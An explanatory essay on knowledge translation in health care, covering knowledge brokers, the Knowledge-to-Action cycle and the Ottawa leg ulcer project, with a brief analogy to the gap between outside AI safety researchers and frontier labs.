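# Knowledge brokers, boundary spanners and the Knowledge-to-Action cycle

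## Why research fails to reach practice, and who can carry it

Knowledge translation is the whole process of getting research findings used in practice or policy. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), Canada's federal funder of health research, formally defined the term in 2000. Interest in the subject grew from the observation that doctors, nurses and health officials often carry on as before after researchers have shown that something else works better. One remedy is to appoint people, usually called knowledge brokers, who work between researchers and practitioners. Another is to plan the move from finding to practice in stages, as the Knowledge-to-Action framework of 2006 does. Both remedies rest on a view of how large the gap between research and practice is and why it persists.

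### The gap in medicine

*Lost in Knowledge Translation* (Graham, Logan and colleagues, 2006), the paper that introduced the framework, cited figures from the United States and the Netherlands that are now dated. Researchers there had estimated that 30% to 45% of patients were not receiving care in line with the scientific evidence, and that 20% to 25% of the care provided was unnecessary or potentially harmful. Doctors underprescribed statins to stroke patients, although several randomised trials had shown a benefit, and overprescribed antibiotics to children with coughs and colds. Some treatments became common before anyone had shown that they helped.

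Later estimates are similar. *The three numbers you need to know about healthcare* (Braithwaite, Glasziou and Westbrook, 2020) drew on large studies in the United States, England and Australia to put the share of care that follows guidelines at about 60%, and argued that this figure had hardly moved in three decades. In *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia* (Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, 2024), trained nurses checked the records of 294 residents in 25 South Australian care homes, comparing three months of care in 2021 with 236 indicators taken from clinical guidelines. Overall adherence was 53.2% (95% confidence interval 48.6% to 57.7%). It ranged from 81.3% for bladder and bowel care to 12.2% for depression, though the depression estimate is very imprecise (1.6% to 36.8%). The sample left out privately run homes, only 13 of the 24 providers approached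 took part, and a review of records misses any care that nobody wrote down, so the 53% is not a reliable national average or evidence of a decline from 60%.

Evidence takes a long time to reach practice, but no single figure describes the lag, including the 17 years that funders and researchers like to cite. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, traced that figure to a paper that Balas and Boren published in 2000, and found that 77 of 135 recent articles citing the paper did so for the 17 years. Balas and Boren themselves calculated an average of 15.6 years for a finding to reach a 50% rate of use, with about 6.3 years before it appeared in reviews and textbooks and another 9.3 before it reached that rate. The earlier studies they summarised did average 17 years, but the times varied widely by specialty and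 by what each study counted as reaching practice. Khan and colleagues later timed five cancer-control practices, including mammography and HPV vaccination, and found a range of 13 to 21 years with an average of 15, according to *So what?*, a 2025 paper on the impact of implementation science.

Some lag between research and practice is desirable, because some conclusions turn out to be false or become obsolete. Graham and colleagues cite a check on the conclusions of cirrhosis and hepatitis studies published between 1945 and 1999. By 2000, 60% of the conclusions still held, 19% were obsolete and 21% were false. *Surgical implementation gap*, a study of how surgical trials affected practice in England, found that when surgeons did not follow a trial, they and their professional societies had generally considered it alongside other evidence and often had plausible reasons for not changing practice.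 A mismatch between a finding and practice therefore warrants a closer look but does not prove that anyone failed.

### Two communities, or a spectrum

The standard explanation for the gap dates from 1979, when Caplan proposed that researchers and policy makers form "two communities". He adapted the idea from C. P. Snow, who had argued that scientists and literary scholars belong to two cultures. On this account, researchers and officials have different incentives, because researchers get ahead by adding to knowledge and officials by keeping programmes running. A study may also take years, while an official may have to decide within days. Scientific writing is technical and full of qualifications, but officials need something that colleagues and the public can understand immediately. Researchers then come to see governments as short-sighted and ideological, while officials come to see research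 as irrelevant to the problems they face.

Newman, Cherney and Head (2015), in *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, tested this theory by surveying 2,084 public servants in Australian federal and state agencies and interviewing 126. As the theory would predict, many respondents did not value academic research highly or use it often in preparing advice. But 60.7% had written at least one document in the past year that drew on it, and 58.3% searched bibliographic databases. Access was part of the problem, as 30% always or usually had difficulty getting the full text of articles. Newman and colleagues concluded that officials lie along a spectrum of engagement with research, and that the theory also wrongly groups politicians with civil servants, who have different motives. The percentages are rough because the sample was not random. Managers passed the questionnaire on, and staff chose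 whether to answer it. The finding that a sizeable group of officials uses research is more reliable, since earlier surveys in Canada, the United States and Britain found the same.

The differences in incentives, timescale and language seem real, but they vary in degree. That matters for anyone appointing a go-between, because some people on the practitioners' side already share some of the researchers' outlook and habits.

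It also helps to explain why publication alone rarely changes much. Graham and colleagues borrow a distinction from the health policy researcher Jonathan Lomas between diffusion, dissemination and implementation. Diffusion is passive, like putting an article in a journal or on the web. Dissemination means tailoring a message to a particular audience. Implementation is a systematic effort to get people to adopt the finding. Publication only makes practitioners aware of a finding. They may also lack the skill to apply it, have settled habits, or work in an organisation with the wrong staffing, equipment or payment rules. For example, one of the Australian indicators requires staff to reposition residents with pressure injuries at least every four hours. A nurse who knows this guideline may be unable to follow it because too few colleagues are on the night shift.

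Reviews of trials mostly bear this out. *Printed educational materials*, a Cochrane review by Giguère, Zomahoun and colleagues, found that printed materials alone may slightly improve what health professionals do, compared with doing nothing. Half of the randomised trials behind that result were at risk of selection bias. Dobbins, Robeson and colleagues (2009) reached a similar view of one-way, passive methods in *A description of a knowledge broker role*, and thought face-to-face contact more promising.

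### Broker, boundary spanner, gatekeeper

The field has no agreed vocabulary. Graham and colleagues looked at 33 agencies that fund applied research in nine countries and counted 29 terms for all or part of the process of putting research into practice. The first term to define is uptake, which means a change in what practitioners do because of a research finding, not just awareness of it.

The people who might bring uptake about go by several names as well:

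- A **boundary spanner** is anyone whose work regularly crosses the border of an organisation or profession, whether or not passing on research is their task.
- A **gatekeeper** is a member of an organisation who follows outside work and passes it to colleagues in terms they can use.
- A **knowledge broker** is a person or group whose task is to help one side use what the other side knows, by managing knowledge, linking people and building skills.

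A sales representative who spends the week with customers is a boundary spanner, but not a gatekeeper or a broker. An engineer who reads the journals and tells her team over lunch which results affect their project is a gatekeeper. She is not a broker, because nobody gave her that job and she may be reading mainly for her own purposes. The English-speaking broker in the Canadian trial that Dobbins and colleagues describe worked with 30 public health departments and belonged to none of them, so she was not a gatekeeper. By these definitions, nearly every broker is a boundary spanner, but most boundary spanners are not brokers.

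Other writers define these roles differently. Haas (2015), in *Crowding at the frontier*, reviewed 113 works on the three roles and treated gatekeepers as boundary spanners who specialise in knowledge. For brokers, Haas adopted the majority view that they link groups to which they do not themselves belong. A definition based on the broker's task also allows for brokers who belong to one of the groups, such as one employed by a hospital to work with its own staff. "Gatekeeper" also has an older meaning, from Kurt Lewin's work in 1947, of someone who controls what gets through, such as an editor choosing what to print. Network researchers use "broker" for anyone who acts as an intermediary between two unconnected parties, whether or not they help anyone use research. *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks*, a systematic review, lists an increase in personal power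 among the motives for acting as this kind of broker.

### The broker's three roles and some near neighbours

Ward, House and Hamer (2009), in *Knowledge brokering*, draw on earlier work to describe three roles for a broker. As a knowledge manager, the broker finds, sifts and summarises evidence. As a linkage agent, the broker brings together those who produce knowledge and those who might use it. As a capacity builder, the broker trains users to find and judge evidence for themselves. Ward and colleagues planned to try all three roles with three teams in an English mental health trust, one of which wanted to start routinely measuring how its patients fared. For a team like that, the broker might summarise the research on outcome measures, introduce the team to an expert who had used them, and teach its members to do the next search themselves.

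Several other kinds of helper do some of these things. Thompson, Estabrooks and Degner (2006), in *Clarifying the concepts in knowledge transfer*, reviewed the literature on opinion leaders, facilitators, champions, linking agents and change agents. A workable way to distinguish brokers from other helpers is that a broker acts in at least two of the three roles. The table applies this rule to four common kinds of helper. Its accounts of the opinion leader and the champion follow *Bridging, brokering, and buffering*, a study of school leaders implementing wellness policies.

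| Helper | What the person does | Where the overlap with a broker stops |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion leader | Sways what colleagues believe and do, through a formal post or informal standing | Influence is enough; the person need not search for evidence, make introductions or teach |
| Champion | Drives one particular change through against indifference or resistance | The champion has already picked a side, while a broker may report that the evidence is weak |
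| Academic detailer | Visits clinicians, often one at a time, to talk through the evidence on a drug or treatment | The detailer usually arrives with a prepared message on a set topic |
| Practice facilitator | Works with a clinic over months to reorganise how it delivers care | The work builds capacity, but may involve little contact with research or researchers |

Standing among colleagues is the only item on this list that nobody can assign. CIHR's *Section 3.5.3 Linkage and exchange interventions* describes opinion leaders as people of higher social status at the centre of their colleagues' networks, and reports that programmes built around them produced only small changes in compliance. A broker can enlist an opinion leader, and an opinion leader can become a broker, but someone who is good at one role may not be good at the other.

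The main merit of the two-role rule is that it sorts people by what they do rather than by job title, but it is rather loose. An academic detailer who compiles the evidence and then teaches clinicians to appraise it counts as a broker. So does a nurse educator who circulates a guideline and trains the ward in it, even if she never speaks to a researcher. Some brokers under the rule therefore do no linking, despite the name, so two studies of "knowledge brokers" may have tested quite different jobs.

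### What counts as using research

Whether any of these people succeed depends on what counts as using knowledge. Graham and colleagues distinguish three kinds of use. Conceptual use is a change in knowledge, understanding or attitudes. Instrumental use is a change in behaviour or practice. Strategic use is using knowledge as ammunition to gain power or profit.

The trials of statins after stroke can illustrate three kinds of research use. A doctor who reads them, understands the risks better and prescribes exactly as before has used them conceptually. If she starts prescribing statins to patients who should have them, the use is instrumental. A manager who had already decided to expand the stroke clinic, and then quotes the trials in a budget request, has used them strategically. In *The Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry describes something close to strategic use, called symbolic use,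 in which people draw on knowledge to legitimate their views. Landry also relays a warning that conceptual and symbolic use can become catch-all categories.

Uptake, as defined above, is instrumental use. It is the most demanding of the three kinds of use and possibly the rarest in policy work. A 1980 study of 155 officials in American mental health agencies, cited by Newman and colleagues, found it rare, especially where the issues were complex. The distinction affects how to interpret almost any result in this field. A questionnaire that asks staff whether they found a broker helpful measures conceptual use at best, while a count of prescriptions before and after an intervention measures instrumental use. The 60.7% of Australian officials who had written a document drawing on research could have been using it in any of the three ways, including to support a decision already made. Even a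 good measure of uptake can't distinguish the English surgeons who considered a trial and sensibly kept their practice unchanged from surgeons who never read it.

### Outside safety researchers and frontier labs

A similar gap can open in artificial intelligence. A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Outside safety researchers study AI safety elsewhere, perhaps at a university, a non-profit or a government institute. Suppose one of them publishes a new way of detecting when a model is deceiving its users. People at the lab may never read the paper. If they do, they may find that the researcher developed the method on a smaller, openly available model, because labs generally keep the inner workings of their best systems private, and that nobody yet knows whether it works on the lab's models. Someone at the lab would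 have to adapt it to code the researcher has never seen, measure how much it slows the model or worsens its performance, and find time to do this before the next release. The lab might also have a better unpublished method, in which case it is right to pass over the outside one. Outsiders may be unable to tell this from neglect. The Australian nurses could compare care records with published guidelines, but outside researchers seldom have a comparable record of what a lab does, so even the size of the gap is hard to estimate.

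## Working through the Knowledge-to-Action cycle

The Knowledge-to-Action framework began as an attempt to sort out vocabulary. Graham and colleagues had counted 29 terms in use among research funders. They then searched the web for definitions of the most common ones and found surprisingly few that were clear and consistent. In their 2006 paper, they compared the terms and drew a diagram of the whole process that people could share, whatever they called the process. In the diagram, a funnel representing knowledge creation sits inside a ring of steps for putting knowledge to use.

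The ring, or action cycle, comes from planned-action theories, accounts of how to deliberately change the way a group or organisation works. Graham and colleagues had found more than 60 of these theories by 2006 and kept the steps that recurred. *Using the Knowledge to Action Framework in practice* (Field, Booth and colleagues, 2014) puts the number behind the framework at 31, most of them interdisciplinary or from nursing.

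Other models include much the same steps. *Developing a framework for transferring knowledge into action* (Ward, House and Hamer, 2009) compared 28 models, including the Knowledge-to-Action cycle. Of these, 26 had some kind of intervention, 20 considered the knowledge itself and 20 the context, though only nine began with a problem and 12 looked closely at how people used the knowledge. A planner who follows the cycle is therefore unlikely to overlook much that other writers thought important. The overlap is weak evidence that following the cycle works, since many of the models were untested.

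### The knowledge funnel

The wide end of the funnel, called knowledge inquiry, contains individual studies, which are far too many for a practitioner to read and vary in quality. In the next stage, synthesis, reviewers use explicit, repeatable methods to find, appraise and combine the studies on one question. The narrow end contains tools and products such as guidelines, decision aids and care pathways.

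Leg ulcers are open wounds on the lower leg, mostly in older people and often caused by poor circulation in the veins. Research on them exists at all three levels of the funnel: trials of compression bandages, a Cochrane review of those trials, and guidelines on whom nurses should bandage and what to check beforehand. Graham and colleagues describe knowledge as becoming "presumably more useful" as it moves down the funnel. "Presumably" is a sensible hedge, because a guideline based on a careless synthesis is easier to use than the underlying studies but may be less reliable.

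Researchers can tailor their work at each level. For a new study, tailoring means choosing a question that practitioners face, such as whether ulcers heal as well at home as in a clinic. For a synthesis, it might mean reporting the number of nursing visits as well as healing, because a home care manager has to budget for them. For a tool, it means choosing the format and channel. A Canadian hypertension programme that Field and colleagues examined issued its recommendations as one-page summaries, slide decks, patient materials and a full scientific analysis. An osteoarthritis project in the same review presented benefits and harms as numbers of people out of 100.

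All of this tailors a finding to a type of audience, such as community nurses in general. Tailoring it to one organisation happens in the action cycle and requires somebody who knows that organisation. Different people can carry out the two parts of the framework. Researchers may stop at the tip of the funnel and leave uptake to others, or work with practitioners through the whole cycle.

### The action phases

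Graham and colleagues list eight phases, but their diagram merges the first two, so most later users count seven. The table separates them because people make different mistakes in finding a problem and in choosing evidence. It draws on the 2006 paper and on *Key takeaways of the Knowledge-to-Action Framework* (2023), a short guide from the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario (RNAO). The suggestions about who should do the work, and most of the mistakes listed, are matters of judgement.

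| Phase | Question to answer | Output | Who can do it | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the problem | How far is current practice from what the evidence supports? | A baseline measurement | Managers and front-line staff, with someone who can run an audit | Starting from a favourite finding without checking that practice falls short of it |
| Select the knowledge | Which evidence bears on this problem, and how good is it? | An appraised guideline, review or set of studies | A researcher, librarian or knowledge broker, with a practitioner | Taking the first guideline to hand |
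| Adapt it to the setting | What has to change for this to work here, and what must stay? | A local protocol | People from each profession that will have to follow it | Cutting the part that makes the treatment work |
| Assess barriers | What will stop people, and what will help them? | A list of barriers and supports, with who could act on each | Someone to whom staff will speak frankly | Asking only about knowledge and attitudes |
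| Choose and carry out interventions | What would remove each barrier? | A plan that pairs barriers with actions | Managers who control staffing and money, with trainers | Running a course whatever the barrier |
| Monitor use | Are people doing it? | Regular counts of what they do | A clinical leader or auditor | Counting attendance or satisfaction |
| Evaluate outcomes | Is anyone better off, and at what cost? | A comparison with the baseline | Ideally someone with no stake in the result | Crediting the project with every improvement |
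| Sustain use | Will this outlast the project's money and its first staff? | A budget, a named owner and dates for new audits | Senior managers | Stopping when the grant ends |

The phases are listed in order for convenience, but they can overlap or run at the same time. Planners can also start with a new guideline and then check whether practice falls short of it, though they risk skipping that check.

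### A worked case: leg ulcers in Ottawa

Graham and colleagues cite a leg ulcer project in Ontario as an example of adapting guidelines to local use. The project is well documented and went through every phase of the cycle. However, it began in 1999, seven years before the framework appeared, and Graham and Harrison, who co-authored the framework, were researchers on the project. It therefore illustrates the phases but does not test whether the framework makes projects succeed.

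In 1999 the home care authority for the Ottawa region was spending $1.3 million a year on care for 192 people with leg ulcers. *A Community-Researcher Alliance to Improve Chronic Wound Care* (Graham, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) reports that these patients made up 6% of the authority's clients and used 20% of its supplies budget. The cost led the authority to start the project with a non-profit nursing agency and researchers from two universities.

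The partners surveyed the region and audited the care because high spending alone did not show that practice departed from the evidence. The patients might simply have been very ill. *Continuity Through Best Practice* (Lorimer, 2004) reports that half the clients had no recorded cause for their ulcer, although the right treatment depends on the cause. Only 42% of those with venous disease were receiving compression, the standard treatment. The average client saw 19 different nurses over nine months. These figures gave the partners a problem they could act on and a baseline for later comparison.

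Selecting the evidence was fairly easy, because many randomised trials had shown that compression heals venous ulcers. But compression is unsafe for a leg with severe arterial disease, so a nurse must first compare the blood pressure at the ankle with that in the arm. The audit had found that nurses did not always do this. They needed to adopt the test along with the treatment, because a campaign to increase bandaging alone could have harmed people. The researchers also reviewed ways of organising a leg ulcer service, which became important later.

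*Nurse clinic versus home delivery of evidence-based community leg ulcer care* (Harrison, Graham and colleagues, 2008) describes how the partners adapted the guidelines. They set up a task force with members from home nursing, specialist wound care nursing, family practice, vascular surgery, dermatology and haematology. Its members scored the quality of the existing guidelines with a standard instrument, compared their content, and judged which recommendations were feasible locally. They then sent a draft protocol to home care nurses and family doctors for comment, and scheduled regular reviews to keep it current.

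RNAO advises planners to expect adaptation while preserving the integrity of the evidence. The task force could safely decide which nurse did the first assessment and where, but dropping the ankle test to save time would have made the protocol dangerous, even if easier to follow.

The partners looked for barriers among doctors, nurses and the organisations themselves. Only 16% of the family doctors surveyed felt confident in managing leg ulcers, and half knew that the standard compression bandages work. Lorimer reports that the 226 people with ulcers were under the care of 107 different doctors, about two patients each. Teaching could improve the doctors' knowledge, but with so few patients they would still get little practice. In nursing, no individual seemed responsible for planning a client's care. The agency at first resisted a dedicated team because it regarded wound care as part of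 every nurse's job.

The partners responded by reorganising the service. They divided the region into four areas, each under a specially trained nurse with two or three others to help. Eight nurses took a degree-level distance course before the service opened, and everyone on the team had hands-on training in bandaging. A standard form followed the protocol's recommendations. Clients whose ulcers had not improved after three months went to a specialist. The agency had to change staffing and pay. The researchers often negotiated between the agency and the home care authority, both of which saw them as credible and neutral. They were doing part of a knowledge broker's job without having been appointed as brokers.

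The team's leader, an experienced nurse, monitored use of the protocol by checking clients' charts against it. In a later trial that Harrison and colleagues ran within the new service, about 97% of patients had the ankle test and about 94% received compression. The contrast with the earlier audit's 42% is exaggerated because the trial took only patients who were mobile and eligible for compression, while the audit covered everyone with venous disease.

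### Did the Ottawa patients do better?

The share of patients who healed within three months rose from 23% (18 of 78) in the year before the new service to 56% (100 of 180) in the year after it began. The median number of nursing visits per case fell from 37 to 25, and the median cost of supplies fell from $1,923 to $406. Quality-of-life scores at three months hardly changed.

These are large improvements in healing and cost, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of them the protocol caused. Healing had already started to improve late in the first year, after the nurses finished their training but before the new service opened. The training may already have been having an effect, or something else may have been changing. The nurses who gave the care also recorded whether ulcers had healed.

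Earlier work on leg ulcer clinics gives another reason for caution. A before-and-after audit in London found that healing at 12 weeks rose from 22% to 69% after a move to nurse-led clinics, but two later controlled studies found much smaller gains, from 24% to 34% (not statistically significant) and from 26% to 42%. The Ottawa protocol probably improved healing, but by less than the full 33 percentage points.

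In the Ottawa trial, Harrison and colleagues randomly assigned 126 patients to receive the same protocol, from the same team of nurses, either at home or in a clinic. After three months, 58.3% of the clinic group and 56.7% of the home group had healed, and recurrence within a year was also similar. Both groups received the new care, so the trial cannot show how much better it was than the old care. It does suggest that a health authority need not build clinics to get good healing rates. However, the researchers had planned for 100 patients in each group, enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. With about 60 in each, they could have missed a moderate difference. They followed another 104 eligible patients without randomising them, because those patients strongly preferred home or clinic.

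The trial was still useful to the people who had to decide where to run the new service. The partners answered that question with local research while the service was operating. Graham and colleagues (2006) recommend this kind of local study at every phase of the cycle, as well as evidence from the literature.

### Sustaining the service

Staffing was the greatest difficulty. Lorimer reports that in its first year the team lost nurses to other jobs, retirement, house moves, insecurity and the physical demands of the work. Ontario's government cut home care, which reduced the number of visits, and the agency laid off new members of the team. On quiet days, senior nurses displaced junior ones under union rules, which made it harder to keep a specialist team together. These problems had little to do with whether nurses believed in compression. The barriers to continuing a practice often differ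 from the barriers to starting it, so planners need to assess barriers again.

Managers at the home care authority and the nursing agency also kept changing, so the researchers repeatedly had to build new relationships over six years. Both organisations went through several restructurings. Even so, the partners arranged for the service to continue after the research ended, and the agency used the same method of adapting guidelines to write protocols for other conditions.

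An updated version of the protocol went to three other regions of Ontario, and two adopted it. According to Graham and colleagues (2007), the third did not make the organisational changes needed to support it. The staffing and specialist links around a protocol are harder to reproduce than the written document.

### Using the feedback loops

The third region shows why the framework is a cycle. Nurses there were not using the protocol, and it was more likely to help to go back and reassess the barriers and find out who could change the staffing. Someone who saw only that the protocol was not being used might rewrite it or send it out again.

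Graham and colleagues recommend asking practitioners about their intentions when measured use is lower than expected. The answers help to separate people who do not want to change from people who want to but cannot, and may reveal barriers that appeared only after the start. Suppose an audit six months into a service like Ottawa's finds that only 60% of eligible patients in one area are getting compression:

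- If the nurses have run out of bandages, the planner needs a new intervention, probably a different ordering system.
- If half the team is new and untrained, the problem is one of sustaining use, and the service needs training that does not depend on a single launch.
- If nurses say their patients cannot tolerate the bandages, the protocol may need further adaptation, or the task force may have to look again at the evidence on alternatives.

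If nearly everyone is following the protocol but ulcers are healing no faster, more training or reminders would be wasted. The planner should instead return to earlier steps in the cycle and check whether the local version left out something essential, whether these patients resemble those in the trials, and whether the original evidence was sound. It helps to measure use and outcomes separately, because healing rates alone don't show whether the treatment failed or was never given.

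Planners may also return to an earlier phase when new research appears. The Ottawa task force's scheduled reviews meant that the protocol could change in response to a better trial or guideline, even without a crisis.

### How people have used the framework

Far more people cite the framework than work through it. Field and colleagues searched three databases for papers that cited the 2006 article up to mid-2013 and retrieved 1,787 records, or 1,057 after they removed duplicates and papers not in English. They excluded 911 of these, many of them reviews, commentaries or protocols that could not have reported a completed project. That left 146 papers that attributed some use to the framework:

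| Type of use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited with little or no explanation | 62 |
| Influenced the project in some general way | 39 |
| Shaped the project's design, with no examples given | 18 |
| Modified or combined with another framework | 17 |
| Built into the design, delivery and evaluation | 10 |

Ten out of 146 is about 7%. Dividing by all 1,787 records would be misleading, since most of those papers had no project to apply the framework to. One researcher did most of the screening and all of the data extraction, so the count may be somewhat off, but the share would still be small if a few papers were misclassified.

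Eight of the ten projects were in Canada, where the national health research funder had adopted the framework. None reported using every phase of both the funnel and the cycle. All ten identified a problem and nine assessed barriers, but only three reported acting to sustain knowledge use. Education was the most common intervention, but Field and colleagues point out that limited evidence favours reminders and other help at the moment of decision over education. They suggest that projects chose education because people asked about barriers may name those they feel able to influence, such as lack of awareness, and omit organisational ones that seem beyond their control.

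One of the ten projects, on swallowing problems after stroke, avoided this problem. Speech and language therapists had been trained to use a recommended tool but were not using it. In discussions, they mentioned lack of time, competing priorities, difficulty choosing suitable patients and discomfort with the technology. The project team then helped them select patients on site and supported them individually by email, telephone and in person.

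Monitoring can stop short of measuring uptake, as it did in a project to prevent spina bifida in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The organisers showed women a video about folic acid, and 142 women completed questionnaires before and after. Their knowledge rose, and 95% agreed that the video was understandable, but these results do not show whether the women went on to take folic acid.

The framework is still in use, although later counts cover particular fields and use different methods, so they cannot show a trend. By the end of 2019, 46 published articles in rehabilitation had used it to carry out a project. By April 2025, at least 23 nutrition studies had applied it in part or in full, though most lacked the quantitative baseline data needed to judge whether they had worked. *Implementation strategies and outcomes for occupational therapy in adult stroke rehabilitation*, a 2021 review,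 found that 12 of 26 articles named a theory or framework behind their choice of strategy. Five of the 12 named the Knowledge-to-Action framework, more than any other. In 2026, *Barriers and facilitators to knowledge translation at the science-policy interface* described it as one of the most widely applied models and the second most highly rated in an international survey of experts.

The last phase also remains neglected. *Trainee-led research using an integrated knowledge translation or other research partnership approaches*, a 2021 review, sorted studies led by students and other trainees by phase, counting many of them under several. It placed 34 under adapting knowledge and 30 under identifying a problem, but only one under sustaining use. This is unsurprising because trainees have to finish and leave, and grant-funded projects often face the same deadline. Field and colleagues proposed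 a small change that would help with the neighbouring phases: planners should choose their measures of use and outcome when they choose the intervention.

### What the framework leaves out

The most common complaint is that the framework lists phases without explaining what causes people to change. *Making sense of implementation theories, models and frameworks* distinguishes process models, which describe or guide the steps from research to practice, from approaches that explain what influences the result. The Knowledge-to-Action framework is a process model. Planners who follow it match interventions to barriers, but it contains no theory of which intervention will change a nurse's established practice. Ward and colleagues accepted that researchers had tested the framework as a planning tool, but wrote that its adequacy as an explanation was "largely unknown".

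Defenders can reply that the Knowledge-to-Action framework can be combined with others. *Theory-based approach to developing an implementation plan*, a 2021 study about a decision aid for prenatal screening, used it to organise the work and used the Theoretical Domains Framework to identify possible causes of behaviour. The latter condenses 33 theories of behaviour into 14 domains for analysing why people do or do not act. This combination is reasonable, but a planner with only the 2006 Knowledge-to-Action diagram still has to find a theory of behaviour elsewhere. KTDRR's *Evolution in Knowledge Translation Theories, Models, and Frameworks* calls the Knowledge-to-Action framework a first-generation model pitched at a high conceptual level, and notes that later models, such as the Quality Implementation Framework of 2012, describe each stage in more detail.

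Kitson, Brook and colleagues (2017), in *Using Complexity and Network Concepts to Inform Healthcare Knowledge Translation*, object to treating knowledge as a finished product that one group makes and another receives. They argue that both pipeline and cycle models tend to cast users as peripheral and passive. They propose a network in which problem-finding, research, synthesis, implementation and evaluation influence one another in no fixed order. In their example, a dental expert volunteering to identify the dead after a tsunami finds existing methods inadequate, particularly for young children. Colleagues around the world develop a better way of estimating age from teeth, testing and revising it with the people who will use it, so there is no point at which researchers hand over a finished product.

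The 2006 text answers much of this. Graham and colleagues include knowledge from experience, allow researchers and users to collaborate throughout, and expect people to alter knowledge before they use it. Graham has since argued the point more strongly with Bowen. *Backwards design or looking sideways?* rejects the view of knowledge translation as a linear process, especially in policy and management, where people have to combine several kinds of knowledge and decide while conditions change. The Ottawa researchers also thought their success depended on combining published trials with local data. Still, the diagram is better known than the text, and its funnel, with a finished tool at the tip, makes it easy to read the cycle in the way Kitson and colleagues dislike.

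Their alternative is harder to use. Kothari and Sibbald (2017) reply in *Using Complexity to Simplify Knowledge Translation* that complexity theory helps explain why knowledge translation is difficult but is less helpful for finding solutions. A network that includes every relevant sector soon becomes unmanageable, and it is unclear how to measure its success. The cycle is more useful to a manager who has to improve wound care by next year, as long as people remain willing to question the guideline it starts from.

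The critics have the stronger case on power. *Beyond knowledge transfer*, a 2026 paper on global health, argues that knowledge translation often treats evidence as neutral and its use as apolitical, which hides how power influences whose knowledge counts and who controls its use. No phase of the cycle involves asking who had the authority to name the problem or who will bear the burden of the solution. In Ottawa, the home care authority named the problem, partly because of its budget, and clinical leaders made up the task force that wrote the protocol. Patients gave feedback on the service in surveys. That may have been enough for a project about bandages, where patients and managers both wanted ulcers to heal sooner, but it would be less adequate where their interests diverged.

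In integrated knowledge translation, which Graham also helped to develop, researchers involve the eventual users from the start. But Crosschild, Huynh and colleagues (2021), in *Where is critical analysis of power and positionality in knowledge translation?*, found that writing on this approach still leaves power in research relationships largely unaddressed. Users who are involved may still be unable to block a decision. Planners can partly make up for the omission of power by asking in the first phase who defined the problem, who could block a solution and who would have to do the extra work, and by including some of those people in the group that adapts the evidence.

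Another framework shows a similar gap between citation and use. *The use of the PARIHS framework in implementation research and practice* reports that, of 1,475 articles citing PARIHS (Promoting Action on Research Implementation in Health Services), 1,108 only cited it. Some projects may also have followed more of the Knowledge-to-Action cycle than they had space to describe. The Knowledge-to-Action framework's developers can't control how others cite it, so they aren't to blame for the gap, but its popularity is still not evidence that it works. Testing that would require comparing projects planned with the framework to similar projects planned without it, which neither the citation counts nor the Ottawa results do.

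## What a knowledge broker does

The action cycle describes the work to be done but not who should do it. A knowledge broker can take on much of it, but the job varies so much that it has no standard description. Bornbaum, Kornas and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring the function and effectiveness of knowledge brokers*, reviewed 29 articles on 22 brokering projects in health settings and sorted the brokers' tasks into ten activities. The table groups these activities approximately under the broker's three roles, because one task often serves two roles. For example, a workshop on reading research also introduces people to one another.

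| Role | Activities | Example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge manager | Finding relevant information; creating tailored knowledge products | Brokers turned patient safety recommendations into a department's own procedures and gave staff examples of how these would work locally |
| Linkage agent | Identifying and connecting the people concerned; helping them collaborate; supporting communication; building networks | Brokers helped the parties to a project understand each other's standards of rigour and agree on what the project would deliver |
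| Capacity builder | Developing skills in analysis and interpretation; supporting and evaluating change; making the change last | Brokers ran workshops on writing policy briefs, and the participants wrote 20 and presented them to senior officials |
| All three | Coordinating the project | Brokers kept contact lists, arranged meetings and drafted funding proposals |

### The job from start to finish

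The activities overlap in time but have a rough order. The best-documented example is the English-speaking broker in the Canadian trial, who kept a daily journal. In 2005 she spent a year helping 30 public health departments use research on promoting healthy body weight in children. Her main contact in each was a manager or director responsible for that work.

She began by assessing needs. She asked how much authority her contact had to make decisions, and how well that person could find and judge research. She asked whether the department had access to full articles, trained staff to appraise them, and had recently been reorganised. She also asked about its research culture, meaning how far it valued research evidence and expected staff to use it in decisions. Finally, she looked at its partnerships with researchers and at local political priorities. The answers affect what help is worth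 offering. A manager who understands the evidence but can't approve spending needs a briefing note for her director more than a course on reading trials.

Dobbins and colleagues later thought the broker should have assessed several senior people in each department and had them discuss their answers, rather than relying on one person's view. They also recommend doing the assessment as early as possible, preferably face to face. The third of participants who had very early contact with the broker seemed to use her services more than the others, some of whom did not meet her for two or three months. But this may be because keen participants answered her first messages sooner.

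A broker then has to turn a practical worry into a question that research can answer. If a manager asks "What should we do about children's weight?", the question is too broad to search for. The broker could narrow it to "Which school programmes reduce weight gain in children aged 6 to 12, and how much staff time do they take?" The broker then knows what to look for and what the manager will want to know about each programme.

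Knowledge brokers scan for evidence continuously. The Canadian broker subscribed to mailing lists, journal alerts and automatic feeds from websites, and filed what she found in a reference database. She could also draw on health-evidence.ca, an online registry of systematic reviews with a short summary of each. So she could answer some requests from material she had already read.

Appraisal involves judging whether the evidence is credible, relevant and useful. A rigorous trial of a programme run by specialist dietitians may still be of little use to a rural department that has none. The broker then summarises the evidence worth using. In the Canadian trial, the broker sent decision-makers tailored, targeted messages, which are short summaries of evidence relevant to a decision the recipient faces, along with the full reviews. On site visits she often joined planning meetings and helped staff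 work out what the summaries implied for their programme.

Brokers can save themselves time, and help the participants, by bringing people together. The Canadian broker told departments about networks they could join, and ran webinars and regional workshops where they could meet. By the end she thought a standing network would have been more efficient, because departments across the country were struggling with the same problems. They could have gone online to share literature searches and appraise studies together.

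Much of the training used real documents. Participants asked the broker about the quality of an article, guideline or evaluation, and she helped them appraise it themselves. She also taught sessions during site visits. Dobbins and colleagues had expected these skills to take two or three months to build, but they took about six.

To support the change, a broker has to work on the organisation as well as on individuals. The Canadian broker encouraged managers to ask for the evidence behind their staff's recommendations, helped write briefing notes for senior management, and gave presentations to local councillors. In some of the other projects that Bornbaum and colleagues reviewed, brokers led the development of guidelines and monitored indicators afterwards. Brokers rarely control budgets or staff rotas, so they spend much of this stage trying to persuade the people who do.

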